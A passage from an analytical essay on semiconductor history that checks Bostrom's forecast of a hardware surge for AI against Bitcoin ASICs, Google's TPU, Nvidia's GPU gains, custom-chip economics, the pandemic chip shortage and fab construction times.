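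The companies that designed the first ASICs wanted a working chip quickly, even if it wasn't the best one. ASICMiner's chip was half as fast as the AMD GPU and used a process node from about a decade earlier, yet it was 40 times more energy-efficient and 4.4 times cheaper for the same speed. For a miner who already used GPUs, the gain from the first custom chip was within Bostrom's range on energy but below it on price.

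Comparing chips made at the same node separates the gain due to design from the gain due to better transistors. Later ASICs at 28 nm used about 0.7 watts for each billion hashes per second, while the AMD GPU, also at 28 nm, used about 300. The GPU therefore used more than 400 times as much energy per hash, on a task that suits custom chips about as well as any could.

The first ASICs also arrived quickly. ASICMiner's three founders started the company in July 2012, raised about $160,000 online in August and showed the packaged chip on 28 December. A rival, Avalon, had its chips made and shipped systems within five months, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Bitcoin Arms Race Is On*. Both companies used old manufacturing processes and designs simpler than a processor's. This supports Bostrom's assumption that custom chips can come sooner than new plants, at least for a simple, fixed task.

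Butterfly Labs, which had taken orders before either of them, chose a newer 65 nm process whose masks cost $500,000. It planned to ship in November 2012, but its chip used four to eight times more power than expected, and the company had to redesign all its machines. Butterfly Labs took nearly a year to clear the backlog.

### After the first ASICs

From 2013 to 2015, the best ASICs became about 100 times more energy-efficient, reaching 0.07 watts per billion hashes a second. Taylor says this was 8,000 times more efficient than a GPU, but his own power figures give a factor of about 4,000.

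Most of the improvement after the first ASICs came from newer process nodes. Miners went from 130 nm to 16 nm in about two and a half years because foundries already offered most of those nodes, which the industry had taken more than a decade to develop. At 16 nm, miners were close to the leading edge and had to wait for foundries to develop something better. Catching up was therefore a second one-off gain, separate from the gain from custom design.

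Falling returns pushed miners to make the move quickly. The difficulty of finding a block rose by an average of 13.7 per cent every two weeks. At that rate, a machine earned 57 per cent of its lifetime bitcoins in its first three months, so a chip that arrived a few months late could lose most of its value.

Good design still gave some companies an advantage over their rivals. BitFury's 55 nm chip used 0.8 watts per billion hashes a second, while the first 28 nm chips from HashFast and CoinTerra used more than 1.1, despite their newer transistors. BitFury also connected chips in series, which avoided the voltage converters that made up 20 to 40 per cent of a mining server's cost. HashFast and CoinTerra both went out of business.

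By July 2017 the Bitcoin network was computing 6 billion billion hashes a second, about 850 billion times its rate at the start. That would have taken roughly 440,000 of Bitmain's S9 machines, containing 84 million chips. Better design alone could not have produced this much growth. It also required a huge increase in the number of chips.

### The accelerator wall

Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, tried to measure how much of the improvement in specialised chips came from better transistors and how much from better use of them. They divided one by the other:

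design gain = total gain ÷ gain expected from the transistors

They called the result the chip specialisation return. The total gain comes from published measurements, such as hashes per second. To estimate the gain expected from the transistors, they fitted a model to datasheets for 1,612 processors and 1,001 GPUs. The model uses a chip's area, process node, clock speed and power limit to predict how much work its transistors could do. For example, it predicts that an 800 mm² chip at 5 nm could do about 1,000 times as much as a 25 mm² chip at 45 nm. An 800-watt limit would force many transistors to stay idle, reducing the factor to about 300.

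For Bitcoin ASICs, hashes per second per square millimetre rose by a factor of 510 between the 130 nm and 16 nm chips. Better transistors account for a factor of 307, and design accounts for the remaining factor of about 1.7. Fuchs and Wentzlaff applied the same method to three other tasks.

| Task and type of chip | Total gain in speed | Gain due to design |
|---|---|---|
| Video decoding on ASICs | Up to 64 times | Less than 1 for the fastest chips |
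| Game graphics on GPUs | 13 to 16 times | 1.0 to 1.6 times |
| Neural networks for images, on FPGAs | 9 to 24 times | Up to 6 times |
| Bitcoin mining on ASICs | 510 times | 1.7 times |

A value below 1 means speed grew less than the model predicts from the transistors. The fastest video decoder had about 36 times as many transistors as the oldest one and was made on a much newer process.

The small design gain for Bitcoin compares later ASICs with the first ASIC, so it excludes the jump from processors to ASICs. Fuchs and Wentzlaff estimate that ASICs eventually did about 600,000 times as many hashes per unit of area as an early processor, and that ASICs themselves improved nearly 600 times. These figures imply that the first ASICs were already about 1,000 times better than the processor. Most of the design gain therefore came with the change to a new type of chip, which is what Bostrom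 meant by a one-off boost. Afterwards, the main improvement to the mining method that Fuchs and Wentzlaff mention, ASICBoost, added 20 per cent. Computer Architecture Today, a blog for chip researchers, attributes the small later gains to "computational confinement", meaning that once a chip has a reasonable circuit for a fixed function, designers have few ways left to improve it.

The method probably attributes too much of the gain to transistors. A chip with ten times the transistors isn't ten times faster unless its design can use all of them. Fuchs and Wentzlaff acknowledge that even keeping the design gain constant is hard, because larger chips need new architectures and new ways to program them. Their model also uses data from processors and GPUs to predict what ASICs could do, and they had to estimate transistor counts for many chips whose makers didn't publish them.

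Their forecasts are less reliable than their history. They assumed that 5 nm would be the last process node and calculated how much further each kind of chip could improve by then. For Bitcoin, they expected speed per unit of chip area to improve by a further 2 to 20 times and energy efficiency by 1.4 to 5 times. For game graphics, they expected speed to improve by 1.4 to 2.5 times. The ranges are wide because one version of the forecast assumes that speed rises in proportion to what the transistors can do, and the other assumes diminishing returns. Foundries have since gone on to N3 and N2, so the limit has moved, but without new design gains, Bitcoin miners would still depend on the foundries for improvement.

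Neural networks were the exception in Fuchs and Wentzlaff's data. Designers were still finding better ways to run them, partly by changing the algorithms. One group used a mathematical shortcut to apply small image filters with fewer operations, and others rearranged the data to use less memory bandwidth. These methods helped raise the design gain as much as sixfold between chips only one process node apart. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected this progress to level off as the field matured, but they had only four years of results.

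## 2013 to 2023: neural-network chips take much of the gain

Neural networks are a more direct test of Bostrom's forecast than Bitcoin mining or video, because most AI now uses them. Between 2013 and 2023, Google built a custom chip for neural networks, the TPU, and Nvidia redesigned its GPUs to run them. The first TPU went into service in 2015, and Nvidia's H100 GPU dates from 2022. Both companies have since released much faster chips.

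### From processors to GPUs

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total, such as replacing it with zero if it is negative. Developers set the weights by training the network on examples. Using the trained network to answer queries is called inference.

Suppose a layer receives the numbers 3 and 5 and has two units, with weights (2, 1) and (4, −1). The first unit computes 3 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 11 and the second computes 3 × 4 + 5 × (−1) = 7. If the weights are written as a grid, the whole layer is one matrix multiplication. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights, so each query takes a million multiply-and-add steps. No unit's result depends on another's, so a chip with enough circuits can compute them all at once.

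A CPU has a few complex cores, while a GPU has hundreds or thousands of simpler ones that apply the same instruction to many numbers. *On the Basis of Brain* (Prytkova and Vannuccini, 2020) describes how AI developers came to use GPUs. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software for running general calculations on its graphics chips, which met with little enthusiasm. In 2009 Raina and colleagues showed that a GPU could train neural networks 12 to 72 times faster than a CPU, depending on the network's complexity. GPUs became popular for AI after 2012, when AlexNet, a network trained on them, did far better than earlier programs at sorting images into 1,000 categories.

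This first gain alone was within Bostrom's range of 10 to 100 times, and it required no new chip design. Nvidia was already selling GPUs for games, so developers, like Bitcoin miners, needed only new software to use them.

### How Google's first TPU worked

In 2013 Google projected that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, it would need to double its data centres to run the speech-recognition networks. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that Google responded by buying GPUs for training and designing its own chip for inference, the TPU, with the aim of getting ten times the performance per dollar of a GPU. The team first tried FPGAs but dropped them because they couldn't compete with GPUs. It designed, tested and installed the TPU in 15 months.

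The TPU uses 8-bit whole numbers instead of the longer floating-point numbers used in training. To convert a layer whose weights lie between −1.27 and 1.27, a programmer can divide each weight by 0.01 and round the result to a whole number from −127 to 127, so 0.534 becomes 53. The chip multiplies and adds these numbers, keeps the running total in 32 bits, and scales the result back at the end. Rounding causes small errors, but networks usually tolerate them during inference. An 8-bit multiplication can take a sixth of the energy and chip area of a 16-bit floating-point one, so a chip of the same size has room for many more multipliers.

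The TPU arranges its multipliers in a grid called a systolic array, with one weight in each cell. Inputs enter from the left and move one cell to the right each clock tick, while running totals move down. In the example above, the first column holds the weights 2 and 1. Its top cell computes 3 × 2 = 6 and passes it down, and the cell below adds 5 × 1 to give 11. Meanwhile the 3 moves right to the second column, where the same process gives 7. The chip reads each input from memory once and uses it in every column, and it doesn't store the running totals until they leave the grid.

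Google's grid had 256 rows and 256 columns. At 700 million ticks a second, with a multiplication and an addition in each cell, that gives

256 × 256 × 2 × 700 million ≈ 92 trillion operations a second

Circuits for control took up only 2 per cent of the chip.

### What Google measured

Jouppi and colleagues compared the TPU with an 18-core Intel Haswell server processor and with one of the two dies in an Nvidia K80 GPU. They tested six networks that represented 95 per cent of Google's inference work. Two were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer. Two were LSTMs, which process sequences such as speech and text, and two were convolutional networks (CNNs), which are mostly used for images.

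| Network | TPU speed compared with the processor | TPU speed compared with the GPU |
|---|---|---|
| MLP0 | 41 times | 17 times |
| MLP1 | 18.5 times | 60 times |
| LSTM0 | 3.5 times | 8 times |
| LSTM1 | 1.2 times | 1.0 times |
| CNN0 | 40 times | 25 times |
| CNN1 | 71 times | 26 times |
| Geometric mean | 14.5 times | 13 times |
| Mean weighted by use | 29 times | 15 times |

The TPU's advantage in energy efficiency was larger. Counting only the power that an accelerator adds to a server, the TPU did 41 to 83 times as much work per watt as the processor and 25 to 29 times as much as the GPU. Counting the whole server's power, it did 17 to 34 times as much as the processor and 14 to 16 times as much as the GPU.

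The TPU die was also no more than half the size of the Haswell die, so the TPU did at least 29 to 58 times as much work per unit of area.

These ratios depend heavily on a time limit. The developers of MLP0 required 99 per cent of answers within 7 milliseconds. Large batches of queries let a chip read each weight from memory once and use it many times, but they take longer. The limit restricted the processor and GPU to batches of 16, while the TPU could handle 200 queries at a time, partly because it lacks the features that make other chips faster on average but less predictable.

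| Chip | MLP0 answers per second within about 7 ms | Highest rate without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Haswell processor | 5,482 | 13,194 |
| K80 GPU (one die) | 13,461 | 36,465 |
| TPU | 225,000 | 280,000 |

The time limit roughly doubled the TPU's lead, from 21 to 41 times the processor's speed and from about 8 to 17 times the GPU's.

Slow memory limited the TPU's speed. To reach its peak, the chip had to use each weight about 1,350 times per read from memory. With a batch of 200, MLP0 used each weight 200 times, which limited the chip to about 15 per cent of its peak, and it achieved 13 per cent. Memory also limited three of the other five networks. Jouppi and colleagues estimated that the K80's faster type of memory would have made the TPU two to three times as fast, but the team didn't have time to design the connection for it.

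### Why the comparison overstates the gain

Google was using the K80 in its data centres in 2015, which made it a fair baseline for Google's decision but not for measuring the advantage of custom design. The Next Platform's *Does Google’s TPU Investment Make Sense Going Forward?* quotes Ian Buck, an Nvidia vice president, as saying that the company designed the K80's architecture in 2009 for traditional scientific computing, before the original research on deep learning with GPUs. The K80 also had no circuits for 8-bit arithmetic.

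Nvidia's P40, released in 2016, did have them. Its peak speed was 47 trillion 8-bit operations a second, against 2.8 trillion floating-point operations for the K80 die. The TPU's peak speed was 33 times the K80 die's but only twice the P40's. A chip that was not fully custom had closed most of the gap within about a year.

Nvidia claimed that the P40 was twice as fast as the TPU at inference with a 10-millisecond limit. The claim is weak, because Nvidia tested the P40 on GoogLeNet, an image network, while The Next Platform's figure for the TPU, 280,000 queries a second, matches Google's result for a different network, MLP0. Speeds on different networks aren't comparable, since the TPU handled 360,000 queries a second on one network and 4,700 on another. Even if the claim were right, the P40 could draw 250 watts and the TPU 75, so the TPU would still have done about 1.7 times as much work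 per watt, despite being made with an older manufacturing process (28 nm against 16 nm).

The comparison with the processor was also too favourable to the TPU. Google ran the networks on the Haswell processor in floating point, because rewriting them for 8-bit arithmetic took a lot of work. The one network it rewrote ran about 3.5 times faster. If the others had gained as much, the TPU's advantage per watt would have fallen from 41–83 times to 12–24 times, and its speed advantage would have fallen to 4–8 times per die, or at least 8–17 times per unit of area.

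These lower figures are a better guide to what the custom circuits added, though Google's published ratios still show what the company gained in practice by moving its existing software to the TPU.

### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

Nvidia put many of the same ideas into its standard GPUs. Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, listed the peak speeds of its chips in a conference talk, *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023).

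| Chip | Trillion operations a second | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| K20X | 3.94 | 32-bit arithmetic |
| M40 | 6.84 | |
| P100 | 21.2 | 16-bit arithmetic |
| V100 | 125 | Tensor cores |
| Q8000 | 261 | 8-bit tensor cores |
| A100 | 1,248 | Skips zeros in a fixed pattern |
| H100 | 4,000 | 8-bit floating point |

Dally attributed the gain to four changes:

16 (number formats) × 12.5 (complex instructions) × 2.5 (process) × 2 (sparsity) = 1,000

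Using shorter numbers makes the largest difference. In long multiplication, every digit of one number is multiplied by every digit of the other, so numbers with a quarter as many bits need a sixteenth as many small products. In Dally's figures for real circuits, a 32-bit integer multiplier uses about 16 times the energy and 12 times the area of an 8-bit one.

A chip uses energy to handle each instruction, and complex instructions spread that energy over more arithmetic. Dally put this overhead at 30 picojoules per instruction. A single 16-bit multiply-and-add uses only 1.5 picojoules, so overhead makes up 95 per cent of the total. Nvidia introduced tensor cores with the V100. These circuits multiply two small matrices in response to one instruction. The arithmetic for that instruction uses 110 picojoules, which cuts the overhead to 21 per cent of the total. If the matrices are 4 × 4, the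 instruction does 64 multiply-and-adds, and the energy for each falls from 31.5 to 2.2 picojoules. This is a factor of 14, close to Dally's figure of 12.5. A tensor core does much the same job as Google's systolic array, but inside a chip that can also run other programs.

Sparsity means that many of the weights are zero. The A100 and H100 can skip two weights in every group of four if a developer has set them to zero. Many developers don't do this, and for them the gain in ten years was about 500 times instead of 1,000. All of these figures are based on peak speeds. Some of the gain came from using more power. The H100 draws up to 700 watts, while one K80 die had a limit of 150 watts.

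Dally credited better manufacturing, from 28 nm to 5 nm, with only a 2.5-fold gain, a far smaller share than Fuchs and Wentzlaff gave to transistors in Bitcoin mining. The two methods aren't directly comparable, because smaller transistors also make room for more arithmetic circuits, and that benefit can count as either manufacturing or design.

### Which of the four factors can be repeated

Most of the thousandfold gain came from changes that designers can't keep making, although the name used for it in NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* suggests a lasting trend like Moore's law.

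More complex instructions can add little further efficiency. Overhead is only 16 per cent of the energy used by the 8-bit tensor-core instruction, so removing all of it would improve efficiency by a factor of about 1.2. Smaller number formats could help a little more. Going from 8 bits to 4 could make multipliers four times as efficient, but Epoch AI sees little or no room for improvement beyond that. Skipping more zeros would help only as long as developers can remove weights without harming the network. Manufacturing is the factor most likely to keep improving, but a 2.5-fold gain in ten years is less than 10 per cent a year.

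Dally did expect further progress. He described a 5 nm test chip that did 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 9 trillion for the H100. The comparison favors the test chip because it used 4-bit numbers, inputs that were half zeros, and its lowest voltage, which saves energy but makes the chip slower.

The *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (2026) summary of Dally's talk in Singapore gives a gain of 5,000 times over 12 years. It adds two sources of improvement, a 4-bit number format and packages that hold more than one die. The 4-bit format continues the shift to shorter numbers, which can't go on indefinitely. Putting two dies in a package doubles its speed but also uses twice as much silicon, so it adds no computing per wafer.

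### When a custom chip pays

A custom chip has to earn back its design cost. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2021) puts the fixed cost at about $80 million for a leading-edge chip in 2018 and $30 million for one on an older process. A fixed cost of $80 million adds $8,000 to the cost of each chip if 10,000 are made, and $80 if a million are made.

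Whether a specialised chip is worthwhile also depends on how fast ordinary processors improve. Thompson and Spanuth compared buying one specialised chip and keeping it for several years with spending the same money on a series of ordinary processors, each faster than the last. They calculated how many specialised chips a company would need to make before the investment paid off.

| Speed of the specialised chip | If processors improve by 48% a year | If processors improve by 8% a year |
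|---|---|---|
| 100 times a processor's | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |
| Twice a processor's | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |

Processors improved by 48 per cent a year at the peak of Moore's law and by 8 per cent a year from 2008 to 2013. They would overtake a chip with a twofold lead in less than two years at the faster rate, but would take nine years at the slower one.

This helps explain why neural-network chips took so long to catch on. From 1995, researchers put a custom chip called T0 into 25 workstations to recognise speech (Jouppi et al.). It ran neural networks 25 times faster than an ordinary workstation and trained them 20 times faster, about the same advantage as the TPU had twenty years later. But ordinary processors were improving by 48 per cent a year and would have caught up in about eight years, and few people at the time needed such a chip.

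By 2015 demand was much larger and processors were improving slowly, so the case for a specialised chip was far stronger. But a custom neural-network chip now had to compete with GPUs, whose speed rose a thousandfold in ten years, which is a doubling every year. A design team that took 15 months, as Google's did, had to aim for 2.4 times the speed of the current GPU to match the one on sale when the team finished. For this reason, The Next Platform called the decision to build such a chip hard and perhaps risky.

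A large buyer can still save money with a custom chip that is no faster than a GPU, because it doesn't have to pay the GPU maker's profit. That is a good reason for Google to build TPUs, but it doesn't increase how much computing the world's fabs can produce.

### The cost of losing flexibility

A specialised chip also loses value if the software changes. In 2016 all nine papers on neural-network accelerators at a leading conference on chip design were about CNNs, which did well in competitions. But CNNs made up only about 5 per cent of Google's inference work, while MLPs made up 61 per cent. With a chip built only for CNNs, Google would have needed other hardware for most of this work.

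Prytkova and Vannuccini put this trade-off into a simple model:

value of a chip = efficiency × share of software it can run

Efficiency here means speed per watt. In an example with invented percentages, a general chip can run 93 per cent of all software and a specialised chip can run 14.5 per cent, so the specialised chip has to be 6.4 times as efficient to be worth as much. If AI becomes more common and those shares change to 86 and 28 per cent, the specialised chip needs to be only 3.1 times as efficient. The example shows why growing demand for AI makes specialised chips more attractive even when the chips don't improve.

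The model suits a buyer who wants one chip for many jobs. A company that fills a data centre with one kind of work can accept a more specialised chip, because it cares much less about other programs.

Thompson and Spanuth expected computing to split, with large users moving to specialised chips and everyone else relying on processors that improve slowly. Prytkova and Vannuccini argued that other outcomes were also likely, because buyers care about flexibility too and makers might combine several kinds of core in one "platform" chip.

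Thompson and Spanuth were partly right about AI, since Google kept developing its own chips, as they would have expected. Prytkova and Vannuccini were also partly right, because Nvidia's tensor cores are close to the platform they described. Nvidia put the specialised circuits into a programmable chip that anyone could buy, so most developers could use them without paying to design a chip or giving up their existing software.

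### How much was left for a later surge

Bostrom's range was about right for the gain over ordinary processors. GPUs trained networks 12 to 72 times faster, and the first TPU did 41 to 83 times as much inference per watt. The TPU's lead would have been closer to the bottom of Bostrom's range if the ordinary processor had run better software. Dally's figures for later GPUs exceed the range. The gains from number formats, complex instructions and sparsity multiply to 400, excluding the gain from manufacturing. However, this is a gain in peak speed over an early GPU, and it depends on networks that still work with lower-precision numbers and missing weights.

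The gain from custom chips came earlier than in Bostrom's scenario, because companies paid for faster chips for voice search, translation and image recognition while AI was still far below human level. By 2023, the H100 already provided most of that gain.

Several participants in the 2014 reading group had predicted this. To gain another factor of 10 to 100, a project that reached human-level AI on such chips would have to find a design much better than the latest accelerator, perhaps one specialized for one kind of model or even a single model, and wait for a foundry to make it.

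## 2020 to 2024: the pandemic chip shortage and the time it takes to build a plant

The Covid-19 pandemic was the first large test of Bostrom's forecast that a surge in demand would raise output at existing foundries and then lead companies to build new plants, although AI played very little part in the pandemic surge in demand.

In 2020 demand boomed for laptops, other home electronics and cloud computing. Some industries cut their chip orders because they expected lockdowns to hurt sales, and Data Center Dynamics singles out carmakers for misjudging demand badly. By the time car sales recovered, other customers had taken the production slots that carmakers gave up. Supply was tight before the pandemic. Evertiq's *When will this chip squeeze end?* reports that the research company TrendForce dates the shortage of capacity for 200 mm wafers to the second half of 2019. Chipmakers use these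 smaller wafers mostly for older and cheaper chips, including many used in cars.

In 2021 the average wait for a chip reached 20.2 weeks, the longest since the financial firm Susquehanna began tracking it in 2017. For microcontrollers, the small processors that run things like car windows and washing machines, the wait was 26.5 weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Semiconductor Chip Delivery Times Extend to Record 20 Weeks*. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) treats the shortage as the clearest proof that chip capacity takes years to grow, and reports that the shortage reduced car production in 2021 by about 11 million vehicles, at an estimated cost of $210 billion.

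### Running existing fabs harder

According to the Semiconductor Industry Association's *Increasing Chip Production*, a summary from early 2022, chipmakers responded to the shortage by running existing fabs harder in the short term, finishing plants already under construction in the medium term, and raising capital spending in the long term.

Chipmakers could raise output only a little by running existing fabs harder. The industry considers a fab full when its utilisation exceeds 80 per cent, and the world's fabs had been well above that since early 2019. From December 2020 they ran at over 95 per cent. Going from 90 to 95 per cent raises output by less than 6 per cent.

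Fabs avoid running at 100 per cent because wafers have to queue for machines. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue,

average wait ÷ average processing time = u ÷ (1 − u)

where u is the machine's utilisation. At 80 per cent, a wafer waits four times as long as the machine takes to process it. At 95 per cent, it waits 19 times as long. Real fabs schedule their wafers better than this, but they face the same trade-off, so a fab that squeezes out more wafers also takes longer to finish each one.

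Even without long queues, a wafer takes roughly three months to go through a fab's hundreds of steps, and packaging and testing take several more weeks. A fab that started extra wafers in January would deliver the first extra chips in about May. Yinug wrote in February 2021, in *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage*, that raising output was not like "flipping a switch".

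Chip output eventually grew. The Semiconductor Industry Association projected that chipmakers would add capacity for another 4 million wafers a month between January 2020 and January 2022, an increase of over 20 per cent. Three quarters of that new capacity was running by October 2021. Sales of chips designed for cars were above the old record in every month from September 2020 to November 2021, even while carmakers were stopping production lines.

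Much of this growth probably wasn't a response to the pandemic. The association puts the average time to build a plant at 18 to 24 months, so a typical new plant that opened by October 2021 was under construction by April 2020. Companies can add machines to an existing plant sooner, but only if it has room.

The industry was eager to expand. In 2021 companies announced 39 new fabs, and builders had started on more than a dozen by early 2022. The association expected capital spending to reach $148 billion in 2021, 30 per cent more than in 2020 but less than the shortage cost carmakers. It also expected spending to average $156 billion a year from 2021 to 2025, up from $97 billion in the five years before. These forecasts assumed that demand would hold up, and they came from a trade group that wanted to show its members were doing all they could.

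### Double ordering and the glut

A shortage makes demand look larger than it is. Suppose a carmaker uses 1,000 chips a week and the wait for delivery is 10 weeks. To keep its production line running, it needs 10,000 chips on order at any time. If the wait rises to 20 weeks, it needs 20,000. To reach that number within 10 weeks, it has to order 2,000 a week, so its supplier sees orders double even though the carmaker is building no more cars.

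Nervous buyers make this worse by stockpiling, or by placing the same order with two suppliers and planning to cancel one. If the wait then falls back to 10 weeks, the carmaker has 10,000 more chips on order than it needs and can stop ordering for 10 weeks. A chipmaker that built a plant to meet the doubled orders would have nobody to sell to.

In 2021 analysts disagreed about when supply would catch up with demand. An analyst at Canalys told Fortune (2021) to expect a huge increase in production by the end of that year, since new factories took roughly a year to come online. TrendForce expected the shortage to last until the second half of 2022. S&P Global's *Chip shortages stick around while the world waits for more capacity* (2021) forecast no noticeable effect on supply before 2023.

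TrendForce was closest on the date, but falling demand did more than new plants to end the shortage. In the second half of 2022 people bought fewer phones and computers, and manufacturers began using up the chips they had stockpiled. Some chips still had waits of over 100 weeks in late 2022, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, while makers of memory and phone chips had more than they could sell. The chip industry's sales fell by about 8 per cent in 2023.

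Most of the new plants arrived after the shortage had ended. SEMI (2025), the trade association for companies that supply chipmakers, counted 97 fabs due to start operating between 2023 and 2025: 17 in 2023, 48 in 2024 and 32 in 2025. The peak came about three years after the wave of announcements in 2021. By January 2025, fabs for the oldest process nodes had low utilisation and were recovering slowly.

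S&P Global reported in 2021 that many chipmakers were cautious about expanding, because the industry had a history of booms and busts and they feared a new plant might never pay for itself. Owners of 200 mm fabs, where the shortage had begun, planned to increase capacity by only 17 per cent between 2020 and 2024, or about 4 per cent a year, according to SEMI's *Global 200mm Fab Capacity on Pace to Record Growth* (2021).

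TSMC's spending also levelled off. In 2021 it planned to invest $100 billion over three years, and in the three years to 2025 it spent $101 billion. When demand from AI grew rapidly, the company was careful about which orders to trust. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told analysts in April 2026 that TSMC checks demand with its customers and their customers, mainly the cloud companies. TechSpot's *TSMC plans include at least four more 2nm fabs* reported that in July he acknowledged that adding up every customer's forecast would exaggerate real demand.

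The shortage is an imperfect guide to how fabs would respond to demand for AI. It mainly affected cheap, older chips, which gave makers little reason to build new plants. Advanced nodes of 7 nm and below, which AI accelerators need, made up only about 7 per cent of the world's wafer capacity in SEMI's forecast for 2025. Buyers who pay more could get a faster response. But the shortage also showed that paying more can't get chips from a plant that hasn't been built, and a fab for advanced chips takes at least as long to build as one for older chips.

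### From an empty site to full output

A fab needs hundreds of acres of land, far from sources of vibration such as motorways and railways, because the machines inside print patterns a few billionths of a metre wide. *No Permits, No Fabs* (VerWey, 2021), a policy paper from Georgetown University, reports that a modern fab uses around five million gallons of water a day, and that a leading-edge one can use as much electricity as 50,000 homes. The owner has to secure the water and electricity and get permits for air pollution, waste water and hazardous chemicals before construction begins.

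Builders then put up the shell, the building that will house the machines. It needs space beneath the machines for pipes, pumps and power equipment, and foundations that absorb vibration. Inside, they fit out the clean room, where filters remove nearly all the dust from the air. This work is slow because a leak or a dirty pipe can ruin wafers long after the building is finished.

Next, engineers install the machines, which the industry calls tools. A single EUV lithography machine arrives in 40 freight containers, carried by 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Tools also take a long time to build. In late 2022 some took 24 to 30 months to arrive, so a company had to order them at about the time it started digging the foundations. Once the tools are in place, the plant goes through qualification. Engineers run test wafers and adjust each step until the process gives the same results as the company's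 existing fabs, and customers test sample chips.

In the final stage, the ramp, the owner adds more tools and raises the yield until the plant reaches full capacity. Raising the yield takes time because the effect of a change made early in the process may not show up in a finished chip until three months later. Engineers can run several experiments at once, but they can complete only about four consecutive cycles a year.

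The table gives rough times and costs. TechSpot puts the total cost of a leading-edge 2 nm fab at $25 billion to $35 billion. The shell makes up 20 to 40 per cent of a new fab's capital cost, according to VerWey.

| Stage | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Site and permits | 12 to 18 months for some large US projects | Small compared with the other stages |
| Shell and clean room | One to two years | $5 billion to $14 billion |
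| Tool installation and qualification | About a year for TSMC's second Arizona fab | $15 billion to $28 billion, mostly for tools |
| Ramp | One to two years | Lower profits until the plant is full |

The time for the shell and clean room is estimated as Wei's figure of two to three years to build a fab, minus about a year for tools. The stages also overlap, because the company can order tools while the building goes up and start production in one part of the clean room before the rest is ready.

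A half-full plant is expensive, since the owner pays for the tools whether or not they are busy. In 2026 TSMC expected its new overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points in the early years. At its first-quarter revenue of $35.9 billion, that is $0.7 billion to $1.1 billion a quarter, although part of it reflects the higher cost of working abroad.

### Construction times by country

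VerWey measured how long companies took to build about 635 fabs on new sites between 1990 and 2020. He used SEMI's database to count the days from the start of construction to the start of production. The average was 682 days, or just under two years.

| Region | Average days from construction start to production |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
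| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
| South-East Asia | 781 |

The gap in construction time between the United States and Asia grew from the 1990s to the 2010s. The average time to build a fab in the US rose from 665 days to 918, while the number of new fabs fell from 55 to 22. In Taiwan, the average rose from 610 days to 642, and companies built 27 fabs in each decade. Companies built 14 fabs in China in the 1990s and 95 in the 2010s, when the average there was 675 days.

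Plant size doesn't explain the gap. China built 32 fabs that could each make at least 100,000 wafers a month, taking an average of 655 days per fab, and the United States built none that large. But the US average for the 2010s covers only 22 projects, so it can be misleading. A single project that lasted nine years would raise it by more than 100 days, and owners do sometimes stop work for years, as Intel did at its Fab 42 in 2014.

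VerWey blames the slow pace in the United States partly on permits. His figures give little support for this, because he measures from the start of construction and leaves out the time companies spend getting permits beforehand. Permits could still cause some delay during construction, but most of the difference he measured must have other causes.

The engineering company Exyte, which designs and builds fabs, found a larger gap. It estimated that building a fab takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. In VerWey's data for the 2010s, the United States was about nine months slower than Taiwan. Exyte's figures include permits and design, which VerWey's leave out. If the two sets of figures were otherwise comparable, those stages would account for the other ten months of Exyte's gap. The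 figures probably aren't fully comparable, since Exyte's total for Taiwan is shorter than VerWey's average even though it includes more stages. Exyte may count only the time until the building is ready for tools.

### Arizona, Kumamoto and Tainan

TSMC built plants in three countries after the shortage began, which makes it possible to compare places while keeping the company the same.

TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in 2020 and began construction in 2021. The building work took up to three years, according to Hartware's *TSMCs 3-nm-Produktion in Arizona startet früher als geplant* (2026). In July 2023 TSMC postponed the start of production from 2024 to 2025 because it couldn't find enough skilled workers to install the equipment, but production started at the end of 2024. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that in July 2026, five years after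 construction began, the plant was still increasing its output but had begun to contribute to profits.

TSMC and its partners started building a fab in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, in April 2022 and held an opening ceremony in February 2024. The fab began mass production at the end of 2024, according to The Tribune's *TSMC advances Arizona Fab 2 mass production to second half of 2027*. It caught up with Arizona despite starting a year later, partly because it makes older types of chip, using processes that TSMC had run for years. It still took 32 months, more than a year longer than the average for Japan in VerWey's data.

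The Kumamoto plant was also a product of the shortage, and the market had changed by the time it opened. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* reported that TSMC had been moving older machines there from Taiwan to help the plant become profitable. TSMC had already written off the full cost of these machines, so the plant would break even sooner.

Taiwan is the fastest of the three, going by TSMC's own schedule. In October 2026 Wei announced another 3 nm fab in Tainan and said it would reach volume production in the first half of 2028, according to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of the company's results. This is still only a plan, but it would take 15 to 20 months from the announcement, less than the two years that Wei gives as the minimum for building a fab. TSMC already runs a large group of fabs in Tainan, so it may have started some preparation before the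 announcement, and it doesn't have to train an entirely new workforce.

TSMC has become faster at building fabs in Arizona. It had finished the building for its second fab there by April 2026, was installing tools in October and expected to begin volume production in the third quarter of 2027, instead of 2028 as earlier planned. Hartware attributes the improvement to experience with local suppliers, regulations and project management, and reports that TSMC has cut the time to set up a fab abroad from about six quarters to four or five. This figure must cover only part of the work, since the first Arizona building alone took up to twelve quarters.

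### Physical limits, permits, labour and choice

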